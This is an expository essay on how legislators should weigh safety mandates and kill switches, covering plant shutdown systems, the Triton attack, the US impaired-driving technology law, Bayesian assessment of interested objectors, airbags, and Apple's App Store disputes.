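Refineries and chemical plants have used automatic shutdown for decades, and it attracts much less opposition. For example, a chemical reactor might normally run at a pressure of 10 bar and might burst at 20. A control computer adjusts the heating to keep the pressure steady. A separate *safety instrumented system* has its own pressure sensors, computer and fuel valve. At 15 bar it cuts off the fuel, whatever the control computer is doing. It has to be independent because the emergency may have started with a fault in the control computer or one of its sensors.

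Engineers also plan for the safety system itself to fail. They choose a *fail-safe state*, the condition in which a broken system does the least harm, and design the equipment to enter it automatically. For example, electric power or compressed air holds a fuel valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the power fails or someone cuts the cable. Train brakes also engage when they lose air pressure.

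This arrangement makes *false trips*, shutdowns without an emergency, more likely. They cost money, and they can be dangerous too, because stopping and restarting a plant puts it through unusual conditions. Engineers reduce them by having several sensors vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of developing a false alarm in a given month, which lasts until the end of the month, and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency:

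| Arrangement | Chance of a false trip in a month | Chance of missing an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip the system | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, engineers have to choose which kind of error to reduce. Majority voting among three sensors reduces both kinds, because two sensors have to be wrong together to give a wrong result. For example, if each sensor had a 1% chance of error and failed independently, the chance of a wrong result would be about 0.03% (3 possible pairs × 1% × 1%). Voting doesn't help if a technician calibrates all three wrongly.

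Plant owners accept these systems partly because they control them and would suffer most from an explosion. A shutdown normally affects one unit or site, and engineers know in advance what a safe stop looks like. Factories can therefore put emergency stop buttons within everyone's reach. If someone presses one as a prank, a machine stops, and somebody can restart it after checking that it is safe.

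Safety systems can themselves become targets. In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The attackers installed malware, later named Triton, that could rewrite a controller's program. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block such changes, but the switches were set to allow them.

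Each Triconex controller has three processors that check one another. Because the attackers made a mistake, their new code failed a check, and the controllers went into their fail-safe state and shut down part of the plant. Investigators of the shutdown found the malware, and the security company FireEye described it publicly in December 2017. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the attack.

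The attackers had far easier ways to cause a false trip than rewriting the program, and FireEye thought they were probably developing a way to cause physical damage. If they had quietly disabled the safety system and then used the main controls to push the reactor beyond its limits, there might have been no automatic protection left. The case supports the claim that a safeguard adds to the attack surface. It is weak evidence for removing the safeguard, since an attacker who controlled a plant without one could cause the same damage with less work. A better remedy is to restore the safeguard's independence by keeping the safety controllers off shared networks and the key in the locked position.

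### The impaired-driving law

Courts and state agencies in the United States can already require convicted drunk drivers to install an ignition interlock, which keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Some interlocks require more tests during a journey, but failing one doesn't cut the engine, because stopping a moving car could cause a crash. NHTSA considers interlocks proven effective for these drivers. The 2021 law on impaired driving would extend the idea to every new car, with a detector that works without the driver having to do anything.

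The law does not include a remote switch, but opponents still say it does. Corr (2026) reported in July that Representative Russ Fulcher of Idaho, a main co-sponsor of the repeal bill, said the mechanism would let a third party shut off a driver's vehicle.

The law's text does not forbid a remote connection, however. Joseph Lazzarotti, an attorney quoted in *‘Kill Switch’ Drunk Driving Prevention Technology Raises Concerns for Grassroots Activists* (Roberts, 2026), notes that the law does not specify where a car may send or store the data. He also raises the possibility of a cyberattack on a whole fleet.

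In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep through its entertainment system's mobile connection and disabled its transmission on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. An impairment detector would be exposed to such an attack if carmakers connected it, directly or through the car's other computers, to an outside network. Justin Brookman, Consumer Reports' privacy specialist, says in its article *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* that driver-monitoring sensors should work only within the car and send nothing to the manufacturer or data brokers.

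The law set a deadline of November 2024 for NHTSA's final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years, to 15 November 2027. In January 2024 NHTSA published an advance notice, which asks the public for information before the agency proposes a rule, and received more than 3,000 comments. It had still not proposed a rule in late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate. The law gives carmakers at least two years to comply with a final rule, so one issued on the last day of the extension would not apply before late 2029.

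Testing is one cause of the delay. A federal car-safety standard needs an objective test, so that manufacturers can tell whether a car will pass before they sell it. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it can't try its test methods on a production car because none has a breath or touch sensor. The agency also lists cybersecurity and privacy among the issues it must settle before proposing a rule.

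Opponents in Congress have tried to end the mandate in the meantime. They lost a vote on its funding in January by 268 to 164 (Hoodline, 2026), then drafted amendments in the spring to repeal it, including *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment to block spending on the mandate in fiscal year 2027, but the full House had not taken up the bill by the end of the month. A ban on spending would also keep NHTSA from writing the privacy and security requirements that critics say are missing.

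### Design features behind the outcomes

| Control | Who holds the trigger | What one trigger can reach | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone lock | The owner | One person's devices | The owner can reverse it |
| Texas immobiliser | Any employee with a password | All 1,100 cars | Drivers are stranded until staff undo it |
| Plant shutdown | Sensors and plant staff | One unit or site | The process stops in a known state |
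| Impaired-driving technology, if not connected | The car | One car | A sober driver is stranded, or the car stops in traffic |

The yearly chance that somebody abuses the control, *q*, depends partly on who operates it. Phone owners have little reason to lock their own phones wrongly, whereas a dealership's employees may quarrel with their employer or share passwords. People other than the official operator may also be able to trigger the control. Apple's servers carry out the owner's command, so Apple could in principle issue one itself. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise note that whoever has technical control of an AI shutdown mechanism may not be the system's developer or owner. An adviser should therefore ask which companies and employees could trigger the control, as well as who has permission to use it.

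The damage from a successful attack, *D*, depends on how many devices one trigger can reach. Suppose a stolen password costs each affected driver $200. The loss is $200 if the password reaches one car and $220,000 if it reaches all 1,100. A limit on bulk commands reduces the possible loss even if the password is just as easy to steal. But the limit can also defeat the purpose of a control that has to stop many devices in an emergency, so designers may need to require several people to approve the command in that case.

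The right behavior after a failure depends on the device. A phone should keep working if it loses contact with its maker's server, because its owner may need to call an ambulance. A fuel valve should close if it loses power. Some systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft needs its engines in flight, and a ventilator that stops may kill the patient. Engineers have to provide a backup or a gradual handover before anyone can safely disable such equipment remotely, and the same may be true of an AI service that helps run a power grid.

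## How much weight an interested objector deserves

A legislator who cannot test a safeguard still has to decide how much weight to give a warning about it. When phone carriers objected to kill switches, for example, Gascón suspected them of protecting their insurance income. To act on such a suspicion, a legislator has to ask how likely the carriers would have been to object even if the switch were safe.

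### What a warning is worth

*Bayes' rule* describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 30% chance that a mandate is unsafe is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

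In a hypothetical case, a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a mandate is unsafe, and then a panel of independent experts objects to it. The panel would object with probability 0.8 if the mandate were unsafe and 0.1 if it were safe, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The objection raises the odds that the mandate is unsafe from 3:7 to 24:7, which is a 77% chance.

Suppose the objection comes from a vendor instead. The mandate would cost the vendor money whether or not it is safe, so the vendor would object with probability 0.95 if it were unsafe and 0.8 if it were safe. The objection is only about 1.2 times as likely in the unsafe case, so it raises the legislator's estimate that the mandate is unsafe to 34%.

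| Invented case | Probability if unsafe | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel objects | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 77% |
| Independent panel does not object | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 9% |
| Vendor who would lose money objects | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 34% |
| Vendor who would lose money supports the mandate | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 10% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such mandates, 300 would be unsafe. The vendor would object to 285 of those and to 560 of the 700 safe ones, so only 285 of 845 objections, or 34%, would be correct.

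The vendor's objection is weak evidence that the safeguard is dangerous. People who conclude that a rule must be good because the industry hates it are mistaken, unless the industry is more likely to object to safe rules than to dangerous ones.

These figures apply only when all the legislator knows is that somebody objected. If the vendor publishes an attack that outside testers can repeat, it no longer matters who found it. The probabilities are guesses, and the legislator should think hardest about the chance that the objector would object to a safe mandate. If the panel would object to 40% of safe mandates instead of 10%, its objection would raise the estimate to only 46%.

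### Why 500 signatures are not 500 pieces of evidence

A reader can multiply likelihood ratios when the pieces of evidence are independent. If three panels worked separately and each objected with a ratio of 8, the chance that the mandate is unsafe would be above 99%. Treating each signature on an open letter as independent evidence would make the danger virtually certain if 500 people signed, and would make safety virtually certain if 500 people signed a rival letter.

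Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between specialists who disagree, worked out what a second opinion adds to a first. The reader has to assume that the first person has already signed, then compare two probabilities:

ratio for the second signature = P(second signs, given that the first signed and the mandate is unsafe) ÷ P(second signs, given that the first signed and the mandate is safe)

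If the second person signs whatever the first one writes, they are certain to sign a letter whether it is correct or mistaken, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the signature adds no evidence that the letter is correct. The same is true of a person who signs only 40% of the first one's letters, if they are as likely to sign a mistaken letter as a correct one.

A signature is evidence that a letter is correct if the signatory might have caught a mistake, either by investigating separately or by reading the first person's reasoning critically. Suppose a careful reader would sign a correct letter with probability 0.6 and a mistaken one with probability 0.3. Their signature doubles the odds that the letter is correct, so it would raise the 77% in the example to 87%. But few people who sign a long list have checked the analysis that closely. People in one field have also often learned from the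 same experts, so they can share a mistake without discussing it.

A joint letter does not list the people who read it and declined to sign. An adviser can ask the organisers how many people they approached and how many signatories did their own analysis. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

### Five grounds for trusting an expert

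Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, including how well each answers the other;
2. whether other experts agree;
3. what people who can judge expertise think of each one, including the degrees and credentials they have awarded;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Laypeople usually can't tell whether a technical argument is correct. But they may notice that one expert answers every point while the other doesn't answer the strongest ones, which suggests that the first knows the subject better. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing the subject.

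Goldman advises a layperson who has excellent evidence of one expert's bias, and none of the other's, to trust the second expert more, but only if the layperson has no other basis for choosing between them. A good argument or record can therefore outweigh a conflict of interest.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five kinds of evidence for judging experts. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. Some predictions about mandates can be checked the same way. Film studios said that without the broadcast flag, valuable programs would leave free television, and any viewer could see that major sports and drama stayed. Security predictions are harder to check, because a break-in may stay secret for years.

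*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified view by judging the experts. If that is right, a legislator has even more reason to commission a test instead of choosing between witnesses.

### Advisers who want a particular decision

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a different decision will give only a coarse report. They also showed that advice can be more informative when the two want similar things.

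Suppose a required safeguard's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The regulator wants to cut back the mandate by the same amount, so a danger of 40 leads to a cut of 40. A company that knows the true danger wants a cut 10 points deeper. If the regulator believed the company's exact figures, the company would report 50 when the truth was 40, so the regulator learns to ignore them.

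The company can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 30. The regulator responds with a cut at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for a report below 30 and 65 for a report above it. If the danger is 20, the company would like a cut of 30, but it prefers 15 to 65, so it tells the truth. If it wanted a cut 25 or more points deeper than the regulator did, none of its reports would be credible. A company's rough warning may therefore deserve more trust than its precise estimate.

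Some advisers can't lie, because others can check what they say or the law punishes false statements, but they can leave things out. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman, or a regulated firm, that can conceal data but not misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing, a decision-maker who can tell that data are missing should assume they are very unfavourable to the firm's case.

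If a company opposes a required safeguard and won't release tests it is known to have run, a regulator can suspect that the tests found little danger. Suppose the tests score the safeguard's danger from 1 to 10. A company with a 10 would publish it. Regulators would then assume that a silent company had scored 9 or less, so a company with a 9 would publish too, and so on down the scale until only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. This reasoning fails if nobody knows whether the tests exist. It is also weaker if publication would help attackers, but then the company can show the results to the regulator in private.

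Biased advice can be especially useful when the adviser recommends something unexpected. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek out one-sided sources. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. In the invented example, the vendor's support for the mandate lowers the estimate of danger from 30% to 10%, almost as much as a clean report from the independent panel. But the vendor would support only 155 of the 1,000 mandates, so a legislator will seldom get this evidence.

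The vendor's support is informative only if the vendor would lose from the mandate. The economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s and was surprised to find that some industries feared losing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more liquor while the bars are shut.

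*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) notes that DuPont may have seen the phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, as a chance to gain market share because it held patents on promising substitutes. A vendor who would gain from a required safeguard might support it with probability 0.85 if it were unsafe and 0.95 if it were safe. That support would lower the 30% estimate that the safeguard is unsafe only to 28%.

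Opponents of a mandate can form the same kind of alliance. Security researchers provide a public-spirited argument, and a company that would lose money under the mandate pays to spread it. The company's repetition doesn't weaken the argument, but it adds no evidence. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), by a former regulator, adds that which public-spirited arguments succeed can vary greatly from one administration to another.

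### How far money shifts the findings

Medicine offers some of the best measurements of sponsors' influence, because both companies and independent bodies fund studies of drugs and devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies reported favorable results 27% more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34% more often. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Goldman cites a study of cancer drugs that found a larger difference, with unfavorable conclusions in 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies.

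Part of the gap may be innocent, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work. But Cochrane's reviewers attributed it to an industry bias that the standard checks for poor methods could not explain. Sponsored studies even did better on one of those checks, blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions subtler ways to influence a result, such as how a sponsor frames the question and designs the study. Sponsored studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that matched their results.

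A company that tests a mandated control can choose the worst design the law would permit, attack it competently and report the outcome accurately. An adviser should therefore check which design the company tested, and read the results before the summary.

Declaring an interest doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Biased advice*, Robertson (2011) found that disclosure rules helped laypeople when unbiased advisers were also available, and that having an unbiased adviser affected their performance most. Laypeople were also poor judges of when they needed one.

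Evidence on the cost of regulations is less direct. Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts with later findings for 25 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, but the forecasts came from government agencies, not industry. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, accurate (generally meaning that the actual cost was within 25% of the forecast) for five and too low for two, and the remaining six were unclear. Harrington and colleagues also cite a 1980 study in which industry overestimated pollution-control spending by somewhat more than the Environmental Protection Agency did.

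The best-known overestimate concerned the US program to reduce sulphur dioxide from power plants. Early industry estimates put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton, but by about 1999 companies were trading permits to emit a ton for about $150. Some of this tenfold error may have been bad faith, but the equipment that removes sulphur also worked better than expected, and plants learned to burn much more low-sulphur coal in old boilers. In an earlier case, somebody estimated that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and had to destroy only three cows.

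Harrington and colleagues add, in industry's favor, that protests often delay a rule, which gives companies time to find cheaper ways to comply. If the same rule had applied at once, it might have cost nearly as much as companies predicted. Similarly, a security warning can look wrong because designers took it seriously and removed the danger before anyone was hurt.

### Airbags

Carmakers resisted mandatory airbags for years, arguing in part that an inflating bag could kill a child. They had an obvious financial motive, but the warning was correct.

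In 1984 NHTSA required carmakers to phase in automatic protection for people in the front seats between 1987 and 1990, using either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the autumn of 1997. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, published in 2010, put the total since 1990 at more than 290 airbag deaths in minor or moderate crashes. About 68% of those killed were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers, roughly 180, were children.

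Airbags saved far more people than they killed. In November 1996 NHTSA estimated that they had saved 1,664 lives. In a 2006 NHTSA report, *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, Kahane estimated that they had saved 16,905 drivers and passengers aged 13 or over by the end of 2004, and counted 264 deaths from airbags by the end of 2005. That is about 64 lives saved for each one lost. NHTSA now puts the number saved over 30 years at more than 50,000. But the first airbags raised the overall risk of death for children under 13 in the front seat, who as a group would have been safer without them.

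Much of the danger came from the test NHTSA required cars to pass. In the 1980s most people who died in crashes were not wearing seat belts, so in one version of the test, a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour with unbelted dummies in the front seats. To protect a large unbelted adult, the airbag had to fill very quickly, and some designs could badly injure anyone within the first two or three inches of its path, where children slid when the driver braked.

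By the mid-1990s many more people wore seat belts. The carmakers' trade association proposed an optional test with a more gradual deceleration, which gentler bags could pass, and NHTSA accepted it in March 1997. NHTSA expected this to prevent 44% of the deaths that airbags caused among children aged 1 to 12. It also thought deaths among unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16%.

The results were much better than the forecast. Kahane compared cars that had passed the new test with older ones from 1998 to 2003. In the newer cars, airbags killed children in low-speed crashes at an 83% lower rate, and adults' overall risk in frontal crashes did not change significantly. Safety campaigns also persuaded parents to put children in the back seat. From 2003 manufacturers phased in bags that inflate gently or not at all when a child is in front of them, and in 2008 NHTSA confirmed only one death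 caused by an airbag.

The carmakers had a motive to object to the mandate, but the danger they warned of was real, and anyone who dismissed them for their motive would have missed it. Dropping the mandate because of their warning would still have meant tens of thousands more deaths. A small rise in the estimate, such as the one from 30% to 34%, can still justify a closer look when a child could die and a test with a child-sized dummy is cheap.

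### Researchers and agencies

An independent objector has no money at stake in a mandate but may have other reasons to object. Security researchers build reputations by finding flaws, and studies that fail to break a system get little attention, so researchers have some reason to make a small flaw sound large. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and a second opinion from the same field would not reveal the exaggeration.

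Ideology can have a similar effect, for example on a digital rights group that distrusts any government power over people's devices. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) modelled an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. This adviser has a stronger incentive to look for evidence but reveals less of what they find. Che and Kartik still conclude that a decision-maker should choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. A legislator therefore has reason to listen to a committed critic and then ask someone else what the critic left out.

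The legislator can also estimate how often the critic objects to safe controls. Abelson and colleagues accept that key escrow can work tolerably on a small scale, so their objection to a national system is not automatic. A group that has never accepted any design is more like the vendor in the example, even if it has nothing to sell.

Agencies usually vouch for powers they want. Suppose an agency would call its own control safe with probability 0.9 if it were unsafe and 0.98 if it were safe. Its assurance would lower the 30% estimate that the control is unsafe only to 28%, but an admission of danger would raise it to 68%. NHTSA's warning that even a very accurate drunk-driving detector could make millions of errors a year looks like such an admission, because Congress told NHTSA to require the technology. However, Yandle suggests that regulators try to limit their own burdens, including the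 consequences of making a mistake, and an agency that has missed a deadline has reason to stress the difficulties.

Harrington and colleagues found no sign that the two main agencies they studied understated the costs of their rules, though critics often suspect agencies of doing so. The evidence on benefits is less reassuring. Researchers at Resources for the Future, where Harrington and colleagues also worked, compared predicted with actual benefits for 22 regulations or parts of regulations, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation. Regulators had overestimated the benefits by at least 25% in ten cases, underestimated them in six and come close in six. An adviser should therefore test an agency's claims about the harm a control will prevent at least as hard as its claims about cost.

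## Signs that separate good faith from self-interest

A warning carries little weight if the objector would have given it about a safe control too. Nobody can observe that tendency directly, but an adviser can look for signs of it by asking eight questions:

1. Do the objector's private statements match its public ones?
2. Does it already run or sell the thing it calls dangerous?
3. Does it object as strongly when the same weakness earns it money?
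4. Does it describe an attack that other people can try?
5. Does it say what design it would accept?
6. Do people with no stake, or with the opposite stake, agree?
7. Did its earlier warnings come true?
8. Does it disclose who pays for its work?

The same questions apply to an agency that vouches for a control it wants, and any of the answers can mislead.

### Private and public statements

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of the App Store, where Apple normally keeps 30% of what users pay for digital goods. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let apps include buttons and links to other ways of paying. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links but charged a 27% commission on the resulting purchases. It also restricted where developers could put a link, what it looked like and what kind of web address it used.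 Apple told the court that some of these restrictions protected users.

Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) reprints the April 2025 ruling in which the judge held Apple in contempt. The judge had made Apple hand over internal documents and compared them with its testimony. One Apple rule barred developers from putting an outside link on a page where users could also buy through Apple. Phillip Schiller, a senior Apple executive, testified that showing both together could expose users to fraud. But Apple checked every link in advance, wherever it appeared, and Schiller conceded that the only difference on a shared page was that users might not know which payment method was Apple's. "Confusion is not a security risk," the judge wrote. No document from the time mentioned the concern, and the judge called Apple's justifications pretextual,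 meaning they were not its real reasons.

The judge therefore rejected security, among other reasons, as pretextual, but that finding concerned where links could appear, not everything Apple has said about security. The judge was also unconvinced by Apple's explanation of the commission. Apple's witnesses attributed the 27% rate to a consultants' study dated January 2024, but executives had settled on it in July 2023.

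The documents about Apple's warning screen contain evidence of both good faith and self-interest. The full-page notice appeared whenever a user followed an outside link. One employee who worked on the wording told colleagues that "external website" sounded scary, "so execs will love it". But in a January 2022 email about a similar screen, Schiller had written that Apple could not verify that anything on the web was private and secure. Apple told users much the same. Schiller's concern may well have been sincere, even though the screen also protected Apple's income.

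An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but reversed part of the penalty. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal on one question, whether a court may hold a company in contempt for violating an order's "spirit" (*Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Apple could win on that question without anyone concluding that its security reason was genuine.

Advisers seldom get evidence this good. Apple at first withheld more than a third of the relevant documents as legally privileged, then withdrew about 42% of those claims. Leaked remarks are harder to interpret because they may be jokes or one employee's opinion. The same caution applies to Nvidia's reported private remarks about tracking chips. A lack of documents can also mislead, since engineers may not write down a risk they all consider obvious.

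Officials' private views can also differ from their public case. In 2016 the US government asked a court to order Apple to write software to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, saying that it could not get in without Apple's help. An outside company then found a way in. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that the FBI had not checked thoroughly for other options before going to court, and that the head of one FBI unit was frustrated that the solution had ended the case against Apple. The inspector general did not find that officials had lied, but their eagerness for a precedent was a reason to check their claim that they needed Apple's help.

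### What the objector already does

Carmakers fighting the Massachusetts data law warned about letting repair shops send commands to cars remotely, but they were already selling remote starting, which uses such commands. This suggests they found the risk tolerable when they controlled the service. The warning could still be right, because a system that every repair shop can use has more points of entry than one that only the manufacturer runs.

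A company may also oppose something it once planned because it has learned more. In 2021, Apple proposed scanning photos for child-abuse images. Outside researchers then tricked the matching software, and in 2023 Apple told a campaign group that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. Given the researchers' findings, the reversal was not necessarily hypocritical.

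Apple's payment rules are a clearer case of uneven concern, because the precautions appeared where Apple stood to lose money. Apple required outside purchase links to be *static*, always leading to the same page. A *dynamic* link can carry information, such as who the user is. Schiller testified that the rule kept apps from passing on personal data without the user's knowledge. But Apple let developers use dynamic links for every other purpose, and one developer testified that almost any app connected to the internet needs them. Apple also showed no warning when users paid an outside company for physical goods, on which Apple takes no commission.

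Schiller was still right that dynamic links can carry personal data. When an objector worries about a weakness in some places but not others, the weakness may be harmless, or the objector may be tolerating a real danger elsewhere. An engineer can find out which by examining what the links send.

### What the objection contains

People who want to be believed have reason to give details that others can check. Blaze gave such details about the Clipper chip, which let officials argue about how long the forgery took instead of about Blaze's employer. But a detailed warning can be about the wrong design. CTIA explained how a hacker could copy a phone "kill message", and manufacturers then built a lock that didn't use one. A vague warning may also be honest, because a researcher may hold back details until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

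An objector worried only about danger should welcome a safer version of the safeguard, while one worried about money has reason to reject every version. The carmakers in Massachusetts did not propose short-range access, which was a bad sign. However, an objector can also propose a weak alternative to head off an effective safeguard. CTIA's preferred database of stolen phones would have done little about phones that thieves sold in countries whose operators did not use it. Some people reject every design because they believe that none can work. Their explanation should apply to the whole class of designs, as Abelson and colleagues' argument about master keys does.

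### Who agrees, who was right before and who pays

Agreement between competitors can be weak evidence of good faith when they share an interest in the outcome. In January 2022, when Apple was warning senators about bills that would restrict large technology companies, Google also wrote to express concerns. SiliconANGLE (2022) described Google as Apple's rival. The two compete for phone buyers, but both run app stores that the legislation would have affected, so Google's support added little to Apple's case.

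Some of Epic's allies also stand to gain. Levytam (2026), in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, reported in late November that Spotify and Microsoft were among those urging the court to uphold the contempt ruling. Both sell apps or subscriptions to iPhone users and would benefit from lower commissions. The states don't pay these commissions, but supporting a contempt ruling is different from testing whether the links are safe. Agreement is most useful when it comes from people who would benefit if the objection were wrong, or who have no stake and know the system well enough to notice a mistake.

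Apple's warnings about repair laws can be checked against its later conduct. In 2017 an Apple representative told a Nebraska legislator that a law giving owners and independent shops access to parts and manuals would make the state a "mecca" for bad actors. In 2021 the FTC found little evidence for manufacturers' arguments of this kind. Apple supported a California repair law in 2023, which suggests that the earlier warning was exaggerated. But the California law did not require manufacturers to disable security features such as theft locks, so earlier warnings may have helped make it safer.

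A group's funding can be harder to discover than a company's own interest. ACT | The App Association, which presents itself as a voice for small developers, filed a brief in Apple's contempt appeal. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the group's money came from Apple. A legislator who counted the group and Apple as two objectors would have counted much the same interest twice. But disclosing funding does not make a claim true, and a company can openly fund good research.

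### Apple and other app stores

Apple has long argued that iPhones are safer because users can install apps only from its own store. In January 2022 it warned senators that antitrust bills would harm users' privacy and security (Gurman and Edgerton, 2022, *Apple warns U.S. Senators tech antitrust bill would harm iPhone privacy*). One of the bills would have made Apple let people get apps elsewhere. A spokesperson for Senator Amy Klobuchar called Apple's arguments "a desperate attempt to preserve their app store monopoly", according to SiliconANGLE.

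The suspicion was reasonable, since Gonzalez Rogers had found that the App Store's operating margin was about 75%. But the spokesperson's reply that the bill did not force Apple to allow unscreened apps was more useful, because senators could check it against the text.

In *Letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on App Stores* (2022), Schneier, who had no app store to protect, disputed Apple's prediction of "millions" of new malware attacks on Americans. Schneier argued that another store could check apps at least as strictly as Apple, and that the phone's operating system also limits what an app can do, whoever supplied it. Apple's reviewers, who receive about 100,000 submissions a week, had for years approved *stalkerware*, apps that secretly track a phone's owner. They had also removed an app that could detect tampering with a phone. People already install software from anywhere on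 computers, including Apple's own Macs, with results that Schneier considered "pretty good".

Apple replied in March that most malware tricks people into installing it instead of breaking through the phone's technical defenses, according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, *Apple presses U.S. lawmakers on dangers of 'sideloading' apps* (2022). Operating system limits help less against such tricks because the user may grant the app whatever permissions it requests. Apple conceded that state-backed attackers could defeat the phone's defenses but called such attacks rare.

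Apple also cited a 2021 report by Nokia, the network equipment company, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple blasts Android malware in fierce pushback against iOS sideloading*. Android devices made up 50.31% of infected devices, Windows 23.1% and Macs 9.2%, while iPhones were too few to list separately. These shares depend on how many of each device people own, and Android phones outnumber iPhones by more than two to one. But there were about ten times as many iPhones as Macs, so the typical Mac was far more likely to be infected. That supports Apple's view that iPhones are safer, but it doesn't establish that the single store is the reason, because Mac programs usually also have more freedom to change the rest of the computer.

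A comparison within one operating system is more relevant. Google has long let Android users install apps from outside its store. In August 2025 it reported finding over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in apps from its store. Google gains when people use its store, and it published the figure while announcing new checks on outside developers, but the gap is large enough to make unrestricted installation look riskier.

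At the 2021 trial, Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware. The judge gave this little weight because Apple had previously promoted the Mac as safe. But the judge accepted that Apple's control of distribution helped protect users from being tricked, and left that control in place. The judge also found that Apple could review an app and then let somebody else distribute it.

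Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone users in the EU install other companies' app stores, but the law allows Apple to take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the phone. Apple therefore *notarizes* every app, wherever people get it. Software scans the app for known malware, and a person checks it for basic problems such as fraud. Apple also approves the stores and can stop an app from opening if it turns out to be malicious. In the same package, Apple charged developers on its new terms €0.50 for each user's first install of an app in a year, after the first million. Apple was acting both to protect users, through the checks, and to protect its income, through the fee.

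Apple warned that even this arrangement would create new openings for malware and fraud. The best-documented iPhone malware of its first year or so reached phones by other routes. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky described malicious code in apps on Apple's App Store that searched users' photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. That June, it reported related malware that had reached iPhones through the App Store and through fake websites that abused a system Apple provides for companies' internal apps.

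These cases show that Apple's review can fail, but they are weak evidence that other stores are harmless. The new stores in Europe have had few users compared with Apple's, and Apple checks their apps too, so their record does not show what unreviewed software would do. A better test would compare infection rates among similar iPhone users who do and do not use the new stores. Apple is well placed to collect that data, and a regulator could ask for it.

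### Web certificates approved by governments

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's website sends it a *certificate*, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Each browser has a list of authorities it accepts. Any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so an attacker who compromises one authority can forge a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt.

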